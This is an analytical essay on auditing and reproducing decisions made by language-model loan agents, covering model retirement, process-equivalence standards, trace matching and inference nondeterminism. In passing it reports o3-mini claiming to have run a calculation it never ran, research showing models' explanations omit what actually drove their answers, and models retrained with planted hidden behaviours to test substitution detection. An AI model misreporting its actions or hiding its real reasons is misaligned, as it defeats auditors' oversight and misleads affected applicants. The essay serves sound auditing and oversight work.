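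Sampling settings are also a possible confound. Han doesn't name the four releases or give their settings. But 185 days is exactly the time between Anthropic's launches of Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 and Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, so the four were probably Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. The fall would then coincide with Opus 4.7, the first of them to reject custom temperature settings. If Han ran the earlier releases at temperature zero and had to run the later ones at the default, that difference could account for some of the fall. Han doesn't attribute the shift to any particular change, since a release can alter a model's behaviour, its capabilities and the infrastructure it runs on all at once.

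### What the provider can withdraw

When Han asked Opus 5 for temperature zero, the request failed with a message that the setting is deprecated. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* confirms that older versions of the company's programming interface return an error on Claude 4.7 and later models, but only when the customer asks for a temperature other than the default. The version dated October 21, 2026 removes the setting altogether, even for older models that used to accept it. Anthropic recommends guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt instead, but a prompt can't control how the software draws the next word.

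The restriction has spread to smaller models too. Han could set Claude Haiku 4.5 to temperature zero in the stability test, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, can reject a request with that setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

How much this hurts historical recovery depends on the temperature the bank used for the original decision. If it used the default in March, it should use the default again in September. But if it ran an older model at temperature zero, it can't use that setting after moving to the new interface version.

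Model retirement is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Suppose the bank's agent used Claude Opus 4 to deny the loan in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on April 14 and withdrew it on June 15. An auditor who tried to rerun the application on that model through Anthropic in September would get an error. The recommended replacement, Opus 4.8, is a different model, and Anthropic doesn't let customers change its temperature.

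Opus 4 was not unusually short-lived, since Opus 4.1 was available for 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 for 14. For most of its current models, Anthropic rules out retirement only during the first year after release. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate, so a bank may keep access to a model there for longer or lose it sooner.

Anthropic keeps the models it retires. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, as an exception, still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. It doesn't commit to doing the same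 for every model.

For these models, then, the bank cannot access the March executable, but its central component, the weights, still exists. A bank could try to negotiate access for audits, or a regulator could require it. If the provider has deleted the weights, neither is possible, and the bank would have to rely on whatever records it kept.

Conditions can differ even when the weights are the same. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from several models already in use, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. Text watermarks typically work by slightly influencing word choice so that software can later identify the text as machine-written. There is no evidence that this one affects any decisions, but it shows that a provider can change how a model generates text while keeping the model's name. Han acknowledges that the release study doesn't show a provider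 secretly replacing a model behind a fixed name, and the watermark doesn't either, since Anthropic announced it.

### System changes and elapsed time

Han claims that historical recovery fails because of system changes that nobody preserved, not because of elapsed time. For a decision d that an auditor examines after a time τ, Han adds up the bank's exposure as

M_d(τ) = Σ μ_dj (1 − π_dj)

The sum covers every change j between the decision and the audit. The weight μ_dj is how much the change matters to this decision, and π_dj is 1 if the bank preserved the earlier state and 0 if it didn't. Han assumes that the decision never becomes easier to reproduce as M grows. A longer wait matters only because it leaves time for more changes. A decision may therefore still be recoverable after two years if nothing relevant has changed, but it may become unrecoverable overnight if the provider replaces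 the model.

When several agents share the work, preserving only the one that decides isn't enough. If an update changes how another agent extracts the applicant's income, the unchanged final agent may reach a different decision.

If Han is right, a bank should review its agents whenever something material changes, and an annual review may come too late. The release study is loosely consistent with this view, since recovery held steady at first and then fell abruptly. But each later test used a new release, so the study can't separate the effects of time and updates. A better test would rerun one dated model every month and compare the match rate within that release with the rate across releases. If Han is right, the rate within a release should stay at the same-system baseline.

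The release study also casts some doubt on the assumption that recovery never improves. The number of changed decisions was the same under the third and fourth releases, but the set of changed cases differed, so at least one decision that changed under the third release must have changed back under the fourth. Han could reply that two different systems merely happened to agree, which doesn't bring back the original. That is reasonable, but Han's modal proxy counts such a case as recovered. A matching decision is therefore weaker evidence of recovery than the formula requires.

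Banks that rely on the same provider may all lose the ability to recover past decisions on the same day. Han analysed 24.4 million US mortgage applications from six states between 2019 and 2023. Two underwriting systems, owned by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, evaluated between 78% and 90% of the automated decisions each year. These systems are not language-model agents, but the data show that many lenders can depend on the same systems. The data don't establish that lenders have lost past decisions together, because the filings don't record when the systems' versions changed or whether lenders could rerun old ones.

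### When the new decision is better

Banks replace models partly in the hope of better decisions, and a better model has to decide some cases differently. On this view, a system that recovered every past decision would also repeat every past mistake, so imperfect recovery may be a good sign.

Machine-learning researchers have studied such changes for about a decade under the name prediction churn, the share of cases on which two versions of a model disagree. For models without randomness, churn is 1 minus historical recovery, so Han's credit refresh had a churn of 1.19%. The concept helps separate changes that improve a model from changes that don't. Suppose an old model gets 90 of 100 cases right and a new one gets 92. The new model might correct two errors and change nothing else, or it might correct all ten errors and make eight new ones. Accuracy rises by two points either way, but the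 new model changes two decisions in the first scenario and 18 in the second, 16 more than the improvement required.

Developers can reduce churn by training the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs. This makes past decisions easier to recover, but it can also carry over the old model's mistakes.

In the credit experiment, version 2 ranked borrowers no better than version 1 by AUC, so it is hard to justify the 23 changed decisions on the grounds that the model improved. But AUC doesn't measure accuracy at the thresholds, and Han doesn't report how many of the 23 changed for the better.

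Han accepts that a changed decision may be more accurate or fit a new policy better. But Han argues that historical recovery concerns what the bank actually did, which even a beneficial update makes harder to establish once the earlier system is gone. This argument is convincing for audits, but it also makes recovery a poor target for the system that handles new applications, because a bank could achieve perfect recovery by never correcting its model.

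Asking the bank to recover the decision from an archived copy is more sensible. The bank can then run the March system when an auditor needs it and use its best current system for everyone else. This works with a small model such as Han's logistic regression, or with an open language model on the bank's own hardware. With a hosted model, the bank may lose the old system when it adopts the better one, because the hosting arrangement doesn't let it keep a copy.

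An applicant who was wrongly denied in March may need both the system that made the decision and the current one. If the current system approves the application, the bank has a reason to reconsider, but the approval doesn't explain what went wrong in March. If the current system also denies it, it may have used a different income figure or threshold, so the matching decision doesn't confirm the reasons the bank gave at the time.

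## The view that the process should match under a stated standard

Suppose the auditor runs the loan application twice, and the agent denies it both times. In one run, it compares the applicant's income of 52,000 with the bank's minimum of 60,000. In the other, it makes the same comparison but misreads the income as 25,000. The policy leads to a denial either way, but the bank can defend only the run that used the real figure. The misreading was harmless only by luck. If the minimum had been 50,000, the agent would have denied a loan that the applicant's real income qualified for.

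People who want to hold a bank accountable therefore look at how it reached a decision as well as what it decided, as they already do with human decisions. A loan officer who denied an application after reading the wrong file would have to start again, even if the right file led to the same answer. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about agents. In its tests, agents sometimes found the right answer by reading a caption instead of analysing the video, or recalled a fact from training instead of looking it up. Scoring only the final answers counts these shortcuts as successes.

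Two runs are process-equivalent if they match in every respect that matters under a stated evidentiary standard, σ. An auditor has no reason to insist that everything repeat. Differences in wording are harmless, and it usually doesn't matter whether the agent reads the payslip before or after the credit report.

### When two processes count as the same

Han writes z ≡σ z′ when the processes z and z′ are equivalent under σ. In mathematics, an equivalence relation has to meet three conditions:

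- Every process matches itself.
- If A matches B, then B matches A.
- If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

Such a relation divides all possible runs into groups, and two runs match exactly when they are in the same group.

The simplest way to set such a standard is to choose which facts to extract from each run and call two runs equivalent when all of those facts are equal. For the loan, an auditor might extract the income figure with its currency and period, the minimum the agent applied, the checks it completed, and the decision. The two denials above would not be equivalent because their income figures differ, but two runs that only phrase the same income differently could be.

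Han defines a current and a historical form of process equivalence. With the same number of runs for every case, they are

current form = (cases in which all of today's runs match one another under σ) / (all cases)

historical form = (today's runs that match the recorded process under σ) / (all of today's runs)

The table applies both to a single application that the bank runs five times in September.

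| What happens in the five runs | Current form | Historical form |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same figures and minimum as in March | 1 | 1 |
| Four do, and one misreads the income | 0 | 0.8 |
| All apply a new minimum | 1 | 0 |

Han calls the current form the weaker requirement, because an agent that can't repeat its own process today can't be relied on to repeat an earlier one. As a score, though, it is harsher than the historical form, since one misreading in five brings it down to 0. Han accepts that a low current score doesn't determine the historical one. But if the third condition above holds, a perfect historical score guarantees a perfect current score, because runs that all match the March process must also match one another.

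Han's experiments with language-model agents measure only the current form, so nobody yet knows how well such agents do on the historical one.

### A ladder of comparisons

A bank that has to write its own standard can start from Khatchadourian's five levels of comparison. The examples here apply them to the loan.

| Level | What has to be the same | A difference it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run denies, the other refers |
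| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called | One run never pulls the credit report |
| Order of tools | The sequence of calls, with repeats | One run pulls the report twice |
| Arguments | The calls and their inputs | One run pulls another person's report |
| Results | The calls, inputs and returned values | The bureau returns a different credit score |

The four tool levels nest, because deleting details from one level gives the level above it. Two runs that match on results therefore also match on arguments, order and set, and two runs with different sets of tools can't match at any of the other tool levels.

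The decision is not part of this order because it can't be obtained by deleting parts of a tool record. In Khatchadourian's compliance task, the model GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs of three cases, but its recorded decision varied. A model can reach different conclusions even from identical tool results, so a standard for loan decisions should require the decision to match in addition to whichever tool level it uses.

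The standard may also need rules that fall between the levels. An airline agent that opens a customer's account and then verifies the customer's identity calls the same set of tools as one that verifies first. An auditor would object to the first agent, but probably wouldn't care whether it looked up the weather before or after looking up the flight. A sensible rule would require identity checks before account access and otherwise allow any order.

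When several agents share the work, the standard has to cover what they pass to one another as well as their tool calls and results. The credit bureau may return the correct income in two runs, but the agent that summarizes the file may copy it wrongly in one of them. The two runs can then match on every tool call and result even though the deciding agent reads different figures.

An agent's tool records can also match because it never called a tool. Khatchadourian ran Granite 3.3, a text-only model, eight times on each of 50 compliance cases. It made no tool calls, so its tool sets and sequences matched in 100% of cases. A standard for compliance work would have to state which checks an agent must complete, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the agent was thorough or never looked anything up.

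### Three quarantines

One of Khatchadourian's cases, DQ-001, shows that whether a decision counts as reproduced depends heavily on the level at which runs are compared. The agent receives an invented trade record with a negative price and may fix it automatically, escalate it or quarantine it. Claude Sonnet 4 handled the case three times, and the logged decision was "quarantine" each time.

In the first run, the agent retrieved the details of the problem, looked up past fixes twice, queried the reference data, and called the tool that escalates a case to a human. In the second and third runs, it retrieved the details, queried the reference data, looked up past fixes three times, and did not call the escalation tool.

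| Level | Run 1 compared with run 2 or 3 | Run 2 compared with run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Match | Match |
| Set of tools | Differ | Match |
| Order of tools | Differ | Match |
| Arguments | Differ | Unknown |
| Results | Differ | Unknown |

The logs did not reliably preserve arguments or results, so it is unclear whether the second and third runs match at those levels. Each looked up past fixes three times, but possibly for different problems. The first run must differ from both at those levels, because it used different tools.

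Even the match on the decision is uncertain, because "quarantine" is also this task's default label for answers that the software couldn't read. Some or all of the three labels may be defaults.

Whether the first run is equivalent to the other two depends on what the verifier needs to know. Someone who only needs to know that the bad price stayed out of the database can treat all three as the same. A supervisor who needs to know whether a person was alerted can't, and the decision label is misleading here, because the first run is logged as "quarantine" even though it included an escalation call and "escalate" was a permitted decision. The number of times the agent looked up past fixes probably matters to neither. A reasonable standard for this task would compare the decision and any calls that affect the outside world, such as escalations and repairs, and ignore repeated lookups. Under that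 standard, the second and third runs would match as far as the logs show, and the first would differ. Khatchadourian cautions that the logs don't establish whether the escalation went through or why the runs took different paths.

### Similar runs may not be equivalent

A rule that avoids these choices by accepting any two runs whose measured similarity is above a threshold generally breaks the third condition for an equivalence relation. Suppose two income figures match if they differ by no more than 1,000, and three runs use 49,500, 50,300 and 51,100. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 1,600 and so do not match. If the bank's minimum is 50,000, the rule also treats the first two runs as equivalent even though only the second figure qualifies for a loan.

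Text similarity has the same problem. A common method turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the threshold for a match is 0.9, two texts that each match a third can have a similarity as low as 0.62 to each other, because the angles can add up.

As a result, the score depends on how the tester pairs the runs. Khatchadourian describes reference agreement, the share of the other runs that match a chosen reference run. For the three incomes, it is 100% if the tester picks the middle run as the reference and 50% if they pick either of the others. Han's current form, which requires every pair to match, gives 0. A true equivalence relation can't give 100% on one measure and 0 on the other, because if every run matches one reference, every run matches every other.

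Han suggests that future research should refine measures of distance between meanings to separate legally material differences from cosmetic ones. Such a measure could help find suspicious pairs, but a threshold on it wouldn't define σ. A better rule for the income groups figures by whether they meet the minimum, so it separates 49,999 from 50,001, as the bank's policy does.

### The same actions in a different order

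Similarity scores are still useful for describing how much an agent's behaviour varies. Rabanser and colleagues use two, which they call trajectory consistency.

The distributional measure compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs. If p and q are the shares of an action in the two runs and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

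where the sums cover all kinds of action. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no actions in common. The consistency of the pair is 1 − JSD.

The sequence measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and divides that number by the length of the longer list. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the consistency of the pair. The researchers average both measures over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

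For DQ-001, the first run differs from each of the others by a divergence of 0.115 and by three edits in five actions. The second and third runs are identical by both measures. Averaged over the three pairs, distributional consistency is 0.92 and sequence consistency is 0.60. Distributional consistency gives an escalation the same weight as a lookup, so an auditor who saw only the 0.92 might conclude that the agent had done almost the same thing each time, although one run called for a human and the others didn't.

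Rabanser and colleagues found that agents score substantially higher on the distributional measure than on the sequence measure. Agents repeat the kinds of action they take more reliably than the order in which they take them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". They attribute the gap to weaknesses in how agents plan.

Under these formulas, however, the distributional score of any pair of runs is always at least as high as its sequence score, even for an agent that plans perfectly well. If the longer run has n actions, each edit accounts for at most 1/n of the difference between the two sets of shares, and the divergence can't exceed that total difference. Only the size of the gap therefore carries information about agents. To interpret it, one could randomly shuffle the actions within each run and recompute the sequence score. If the real score is well above the shuffled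 one, the agent keeps to an order.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that adds checks to a login form, sometimes starting with the page that users see and sometimes with the server. The result may be correct both times, but a changing plan makes the work harder to review and undo. Varying the order isn't always a fault, though, because an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked.

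### Numbers and permitted actions

Han tried to measure process equivalence directly, using a rule simple enough for a program to apply. Two outputs from the same stage of the pipeline match if they contain the same numbers, each equally often, and mention the same permitted actions. Wording and order don't matter. A case passes only if every stage matches across all its runs.

With one agent, the smaller local model passed 8 of the 32 constructed cases (0.250) and the larger one passed 3 (0.094). Claude Sonnet 5 also passed 8, but with three runs per case instead of five, which makes passing easier. Every version with more than one agent scored 0 on all three models.

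Han then tried a looser rule that ignores the numbers and compares only the actions. A single agent passed on 18 of the 32 cases (0.562) with either local model. Five agents passed on one case (0.031) with one model and on none with the other.

These results appear to come from runs without a temperature setting. With the temperature at zero, the smaller model's ten-agent pipeline produced identical traces in about 94% of pairs of runs, and identical traces always pass the rule. The zeros therefore don't rule out that a chain of agents can repeat its process under tighter control.

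The rule can also match outputs that differ in meaning and reject outputs that are equivalent. Han acknowledges that it doesn't track which quantity a number belongs to, its units, or negation. An output with an income of 52,000 and a debt of 25,000 therefore matches one with the two figures swapped, and "approve" matches "do not approve". But an output that states the income twice fails to match one that states it once, and "approve" fails to match "approve rather than refer", even though an auditor would accept both pairs as matching. Without knowing how common each kind of mistake is, one can't tell whether the true scores are higher or lower than the measured ones.

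Han also acknowledges that a longer pipeline has more places to fail. If each output in the ten-agent pipeline independently had the same 25% chance of matching across runs as the single agent's output, all eleven outputs would match in about one case in four million. Even if each had a 90% chance, only 31% of cases would pass.

The same arithmetic comes close to the results for the looser rule. If a single output passes 56% of the time, five independent outputs all pass about 6% of the time, or in about two of 32 cases. Han's two results were one case and zero. The outputs aren't independent, and agents with different roles may differ in how repeatable they are. Still, the drop in the pass rate from one agent to five could come almost entirely from the extra comparisons, without any single agent becoming less repeatable.

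Reporting how often each stage matches would be more informative, since that figure doesn't fall merely because someone adds a stage. The rule also needs checking. Auditors could label a few hundred pairs of outputs as materially the same or different, and Han could count how often the program agrees with them. A bank can avoid some of these matching problems by making each agent fill in named fields, such as annual income in dollars, so that a program compares the same item in the same format.

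### A checklist as a standard

Gritta and colleagues write the standard for each task as a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps an agent should take. A language model reads the whole trace and answers them. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and testers can give riskier steps more weight.

They tried this on 15 GAIA questions and 5 new tasks of their own, using three OpenAI models from 2025. In one of the new tasks, the agent had to identify a Formula 1 race and add up the points scored in it by drivers older than 28. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance because it added up the points itself instead of using the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the wrong answer after making a mistake about the drivers. o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, named the wrong race, and reported running the final calculation when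 it had not.

The deduction for GPT-4.1 may be reasonable even though it got the sum right. A bank might reasonably require its agents to calculate debt ratios with a tool, because a model that adds correctly today may not do so next time. Whoever writes the checklist decides whether that step is material.

Two runs are equivalent when they have the same answer to every question, which gives a proper equivalence relation. The total score is a poor substitute for the full list of answers, because two runs that each fail one question out of twelve may have skipped different steps, one trivial and one essential.

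A checklist also measures whether each run meets the standard, which is different from repeatability. An agent that skips the identity check in every run repeats its process perfectly but fails the same checklist question each time. This helps an auditor, who can use the checklist to find a consistently bad process that comparing runs can't reveal.

The study is a small feasibility test. On the five new tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same average compliance, 79.8 and 79.6. Their accuracy was 80% and 60%, a difference of one task. The model that judged the traces agreed with human annotators on at least 94% of the questions. That is encouraging, but on a checklist of twelve questions, an error rate of 5% would produce at least one wrong answer in almost half of all traces. The judge also needs the complete trace, including tool calls that users don't normally see.

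### Who sets the standard

The choice of σ can change the score a lot. Loosening the standard to ignore more details can never lower the score, because any runs that matched before still match. Ignoring the numbers in the comparison raised the larger local model's score from 0.094 to 0.562 with no change to the agent. A standard that ignored everything would give every agent a perfect score of 1. Khatchadourian recommends fixing the comparison rules before collecting the runs, which at least stops a bank from adjusting the rules until it passes.

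US law supplies part of a standard for the denied loan applicant. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, the reasons in a denial notice must be specific, and a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failing credit score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Two runs that deny the loan for the same principal reasons would therefore support the same notice, even if the agent consulted its sources in a different order. If one run denies the loan because of low income and another because of missed payments, they would require different notices.

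Bank supervisors have not written a standard for agents. The April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank can't use it to determine which differences between two runs an examiner would consider material. The bank has to choose its own standard, and an examiner may later disagree with it.

The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law requires. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

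The Act describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It specifies what they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For a credit agent, it doesn't specify whether the log must include tool inputs or messages between agents, and it doesn't define when two logged runs count as the same. A bank could therefore meet the logging duty and still have no standard for comparing processes.

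These standards can conflict, because the applicant needs a few accurate reasons, while an examiner may want every figure that passed between the agents. It makes sense to state a separate σ and report a separate score for each reader, since a single compromise would give the applicant too much detail and the examiner too little.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The requirement to describe the factors "actually considered" is hard to meet with a language model, because the model's explanation may not reflect what drove its decision. If the standard compares only the reasons an agent gives, two runs can match even though different factors drove their decisions.

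Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. When A was wrong, the models justified it with plausible arguments.

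Models that write out long reasoning before they answer do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models have since been superseded, and multiple-choice questions differ from loan files, so the percentages may not apply to a bank's agent today. But they give the bank a reason to test its agent's explanations before putting them in a denial notice.

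Agents can also misreport their own actions, as o3-mini did when it pretended to run a calculation. This is easier to catch than a misreported reason for a decision, because the auditor can compare the claim with the log of tool calls, whereas no log entry records which factor was decisive.

To test a stated reason, the bank can change that factor and run the agent again. If the agent gives low income as a reason, the bank raises the income in the file, changes nothing else, and checks whether the denial goes away. Han did this with the older version of the credit model that denied case 2270. In three tests, Han changed one factor at a time, and each change brought the score below the denial threshold, as expected from the stated reasons.

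A language-model agent could change a single decision by chance, so the bank would have to compare how often the agent denies the loan before and after changing the input. A genuine reason can also fail the test. If the applicant's income and payment history were each bad enough for a denial, correcting only one would not change the decision, and the bank would have to vary both together to see their effect.

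## The view that the whole trace should repeat exactly

Suppose the agent misread the applicant's income as 25,000 in March, and someone at the bank later edits the trace to show the real figure, 52,000. The edit may change only two characters in a trace of 4,000, so an auditor who accepts any rerun that is 98% similar will miss it. If the bank still has the March executable and the agent repeats its work exactly, a rerun will produce 25,000 again, and its trace will differ from the edited one at that figure.

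Exact repetition appeals to systems engineers partly because the rule is simple. Every model output, tool call, tool result and message has to match, so nobody needs to decide which differences matter. When two traces differ, the engineer reads both from the start and stops at the first difference. If the summary of the applicant's file is the same in both runs but the risk rating isn't, the fault is probably in the agent that rates the risk. An exact rule can also reveal that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model, since another model is very unlikely to write the same long text.

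Exact comparison also protects the applicant's privacy. The bank and the auditor can each compute a hash of the trace, a short code that changes if any character changes, and compare the codes without exchanging the trace itself.

This still requires some judgement, because someone has to decide to leave out the timestamps and request numbers in the logs, which differ on every run. But that is a far smaller decision than writing an evidentiary standard for loans.

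### All runs or pairs of runs

Han's exact trace match is the share of cases where all repeated runs produce identical traces, so it is unanimity applied to traces instead of decisions. Pairwise trace agreement is the chance that two runs of the same case produce identical traces. Only the pairwise measure distinguishes an agent with one differing trace from an agent whose traces all differ.

At temperature zero, which also steadied the decisions in Han's tests, the results depended heavily on the model and the number of agents.

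| Test at temperature zero | 1 agent | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement, constructed cases, 3-billion-parameter model | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Pairwise agreement, constructed cases, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.969 | 0.450 |
| Exact match, real applications, 3-billion-parameter model | 32 of 32 | 21 of 32 |

Without a temperature setting, neither local model produced the same trace twice for any constructed case, even with a single agent. This is unsurprising because the software draws each word at random and a trace contains many words. The differences at temperature zero need more explanation, because the model should always choose the word with the highest score.

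### How other customers change the arithmetic

The rounding mentioned earlier can change the scores themselves. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the numbers in two pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,000, the second gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Some operations on a graphics processor, which has many cores working at once, add each core's result as soon as it is ready, but a language model normally uses none of these operations when it generates text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, therefore rejects the popular explanation that they cause the changing order. In the company's demonstration, a graphics processor multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got results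 that were identical to the last bit. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes operations that depend on which core finishes first as uncommon in this setting.

The main cause is that servers process requests from several customers together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently, and the size of the batch affects how a server divides the arithmetic among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core processor adding rows of four numbers. With one row, each core adds two of the numbers, and the processor then combines the two sums. With four rows, there is enough work for each core to add whole rows from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above, so the same row can give 1,000 in a batch of four and 1,010 on its own.

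The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, arriving in the same way, would give the same results. But the bank can't see or control the other customers' requests. When it sends the loan application a second time, the batch is probably different, so the scores may differ in their last digits.

A rounding difference changes the model's choice of word only when two words are nearly tied. But once a word has changed, it becomes part of the text the model continues, so every later word depends on it. A summary that calls the income "modest" may continue differently from one that calls it "low", and the next agent receives whichever version results. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect the model's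 accuracy. The same paper found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the responses.

The output of a mixture-of-experts model can depend on the batch in another way. The model sends each fragment of text through only some of its parts, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that each expert has limited capacity, so other customers' text can affect which experts process the bank's text.

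Researchers noticed the effect well before they agreed on its cause. *Non-determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, first posted by Atıl and colleagues in 2024, documented it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier tests of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores differed by up to 70% across nominally deterministic runs. Those models are obsolete, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but today's servers still batch requests.

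### The price of a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which always adds the numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In the example, the processor would split every row into two pairs even when it had enough rows to keep both cores busy. A post on OpenAI's developer forum summarizing *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the modified server produced only one unique completion. With the modification, one task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

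The open-source serving program SGLang soon adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Later measurements suggest that the slowdown can be much larger than in the forum's example. For a batch of 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation lengthened one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Overall, it reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. The method can also slow responses for customers who don't need repeatable output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower method and cut the server's output by 56%.

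Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. Most fast routines give the same result wherever a request sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each new prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries while the model generates text, to keep the batch size constant. This reduced the step time to 32.6 milliseconds. The system also ties the random-number generator to each request, so a customer who supplies a seed can get repeatable text even above temperature zero.

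The guarantee holds only for the same model weights, settings, hardware and software, and the same division of the model across processors. If the bank replaces its graphics processors between March and September, it may lose exact repetition even though it kept the model. *DiFR* similarly notes that a verifier can rerun a request once and check for equality if the routines are deterministic and the hardware is fixed, but that real services often mix processors and software. The bank also needs a controlled replay, since none of these methods keeps the credit bureau's answers fixed.

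### Promising a degree of repetition

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes that an agent's digital certificate declare how closely a replay will match the original. There are three possible commitments:

- **Full:** a replay with the same input and seed gives identical output.
- **Statistical:** the share of matching characters reaches a stated threshold.
- **None:** the agent promises no repetition, and its certificate loses one level of trust.

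Zhou calculates the share of matching characters by counting the positions where two texts have the same character and dividing by the length of the longer text. This measure is crude because one extra word at the start shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical texts can score about as low as two unrelated ones.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature zero and compared each model's repeated answers to the same prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average score of 0.987, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.617, and Kimi K2.5 came last with 0.169. Few of these models were consistent enough to support a promise that the whole trace will repeat exactly. The exact ranking is less certain. Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions for each model, which would require 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400 without explaining the difference. Zhou also used OpenRouter, which can send requests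 for one model to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts.

The statistical commitment has a more serious problem. Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10 for prose. The average similarity between different models is 0.114, not well below the threshold as Zhou claims, so a typical answer from the wrong model would pass. A later analysis in the same paper puts the best threshold at 0.146. Even at that threshold, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43%, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

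Repeated checks can do better. Zhou retrained three open models to plant hidden behaviours, then compared them with the originals. With ten prompts, the test caught about 99% of the substitutions. However, the retraining changed the models' ordinary answers a great deal, and Zhou acknowledges that a subtler method might not. A high detection rate is also less useful if the test often flags unaltered models, which is likely when a model rarely gives the same output twice.

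Zhou calculates how much a series of successful checks can rule out. If a substitute has a chance ε of failing on any one prompt, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 99% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 50 prompts, this is about 9%, assuming the test prompts resemble the agent's real work. A substitute that misbehaves on one application in a thousand would almost certainly pass.

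Zhou concludes that one unverifiable agent in a chain breaks the verification of everything after it. If the agent that summarizes the applicant's file makes no commitment, the auditor can't use a replay to confirm where the summary came from. Replaying the deciding agent only confirms that it responded to that summary in the expected way.

### The product rule

Han gives a formula for how trace agreement falls along a chain. Let p₁ be the chance that two runs produce the same output at the first call. Let p₂ be the chance that they match at the second call, given that they matched at the first, and so on. The whole trace matches only if every call does, so for m calls

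pairwise trace agreement = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

Suppose the bank compares 100 pairs of runs. If 90 match at the first call and 72 of those also match at the second, then p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8, and the agreement is their product, 0.72. The calls don't have to be independent, because each probability is calculated only from the pairs that matched at every earlier call.

Adding a call to the end of a fixed process can therefore never raise the agreement between whole traces. But a redesigned process may agree more often even if it uses more calls. For example, five agents that each fill in one named field could easily reproduce their outputs more reliably than one agent that writes an essay.

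Han uses the rule to predict the larger local model's pairwise agreement in a pipeline with ten agents, which makes eleven calls including the decider's. A single agent had a pairwise agreement of 0.9688 at temperature zero. If each call in the pipeline were as repeatable as that, the agreement would be 0.9688¹¹, or about 0.70, but Han observed 0.45.

The product rule holds exactly, so the mistake must be the assumption that the eleven calls are as repeatable as the single agent's. To get 0.45, their repeatability must have a geometric mean of about 0.93, which makes the average chance of a new mismatch per call more than twice as high as at 0.97.

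Han connects the gap to context length, the amount of text a call processes. This is plausible, since the later agents read other agents' reports instead of a short case, and a longer answer has more near-ties at which it can change. But the agents also have different instructions, and some tasks may produce more varied text. The experiment can't separate these causes.

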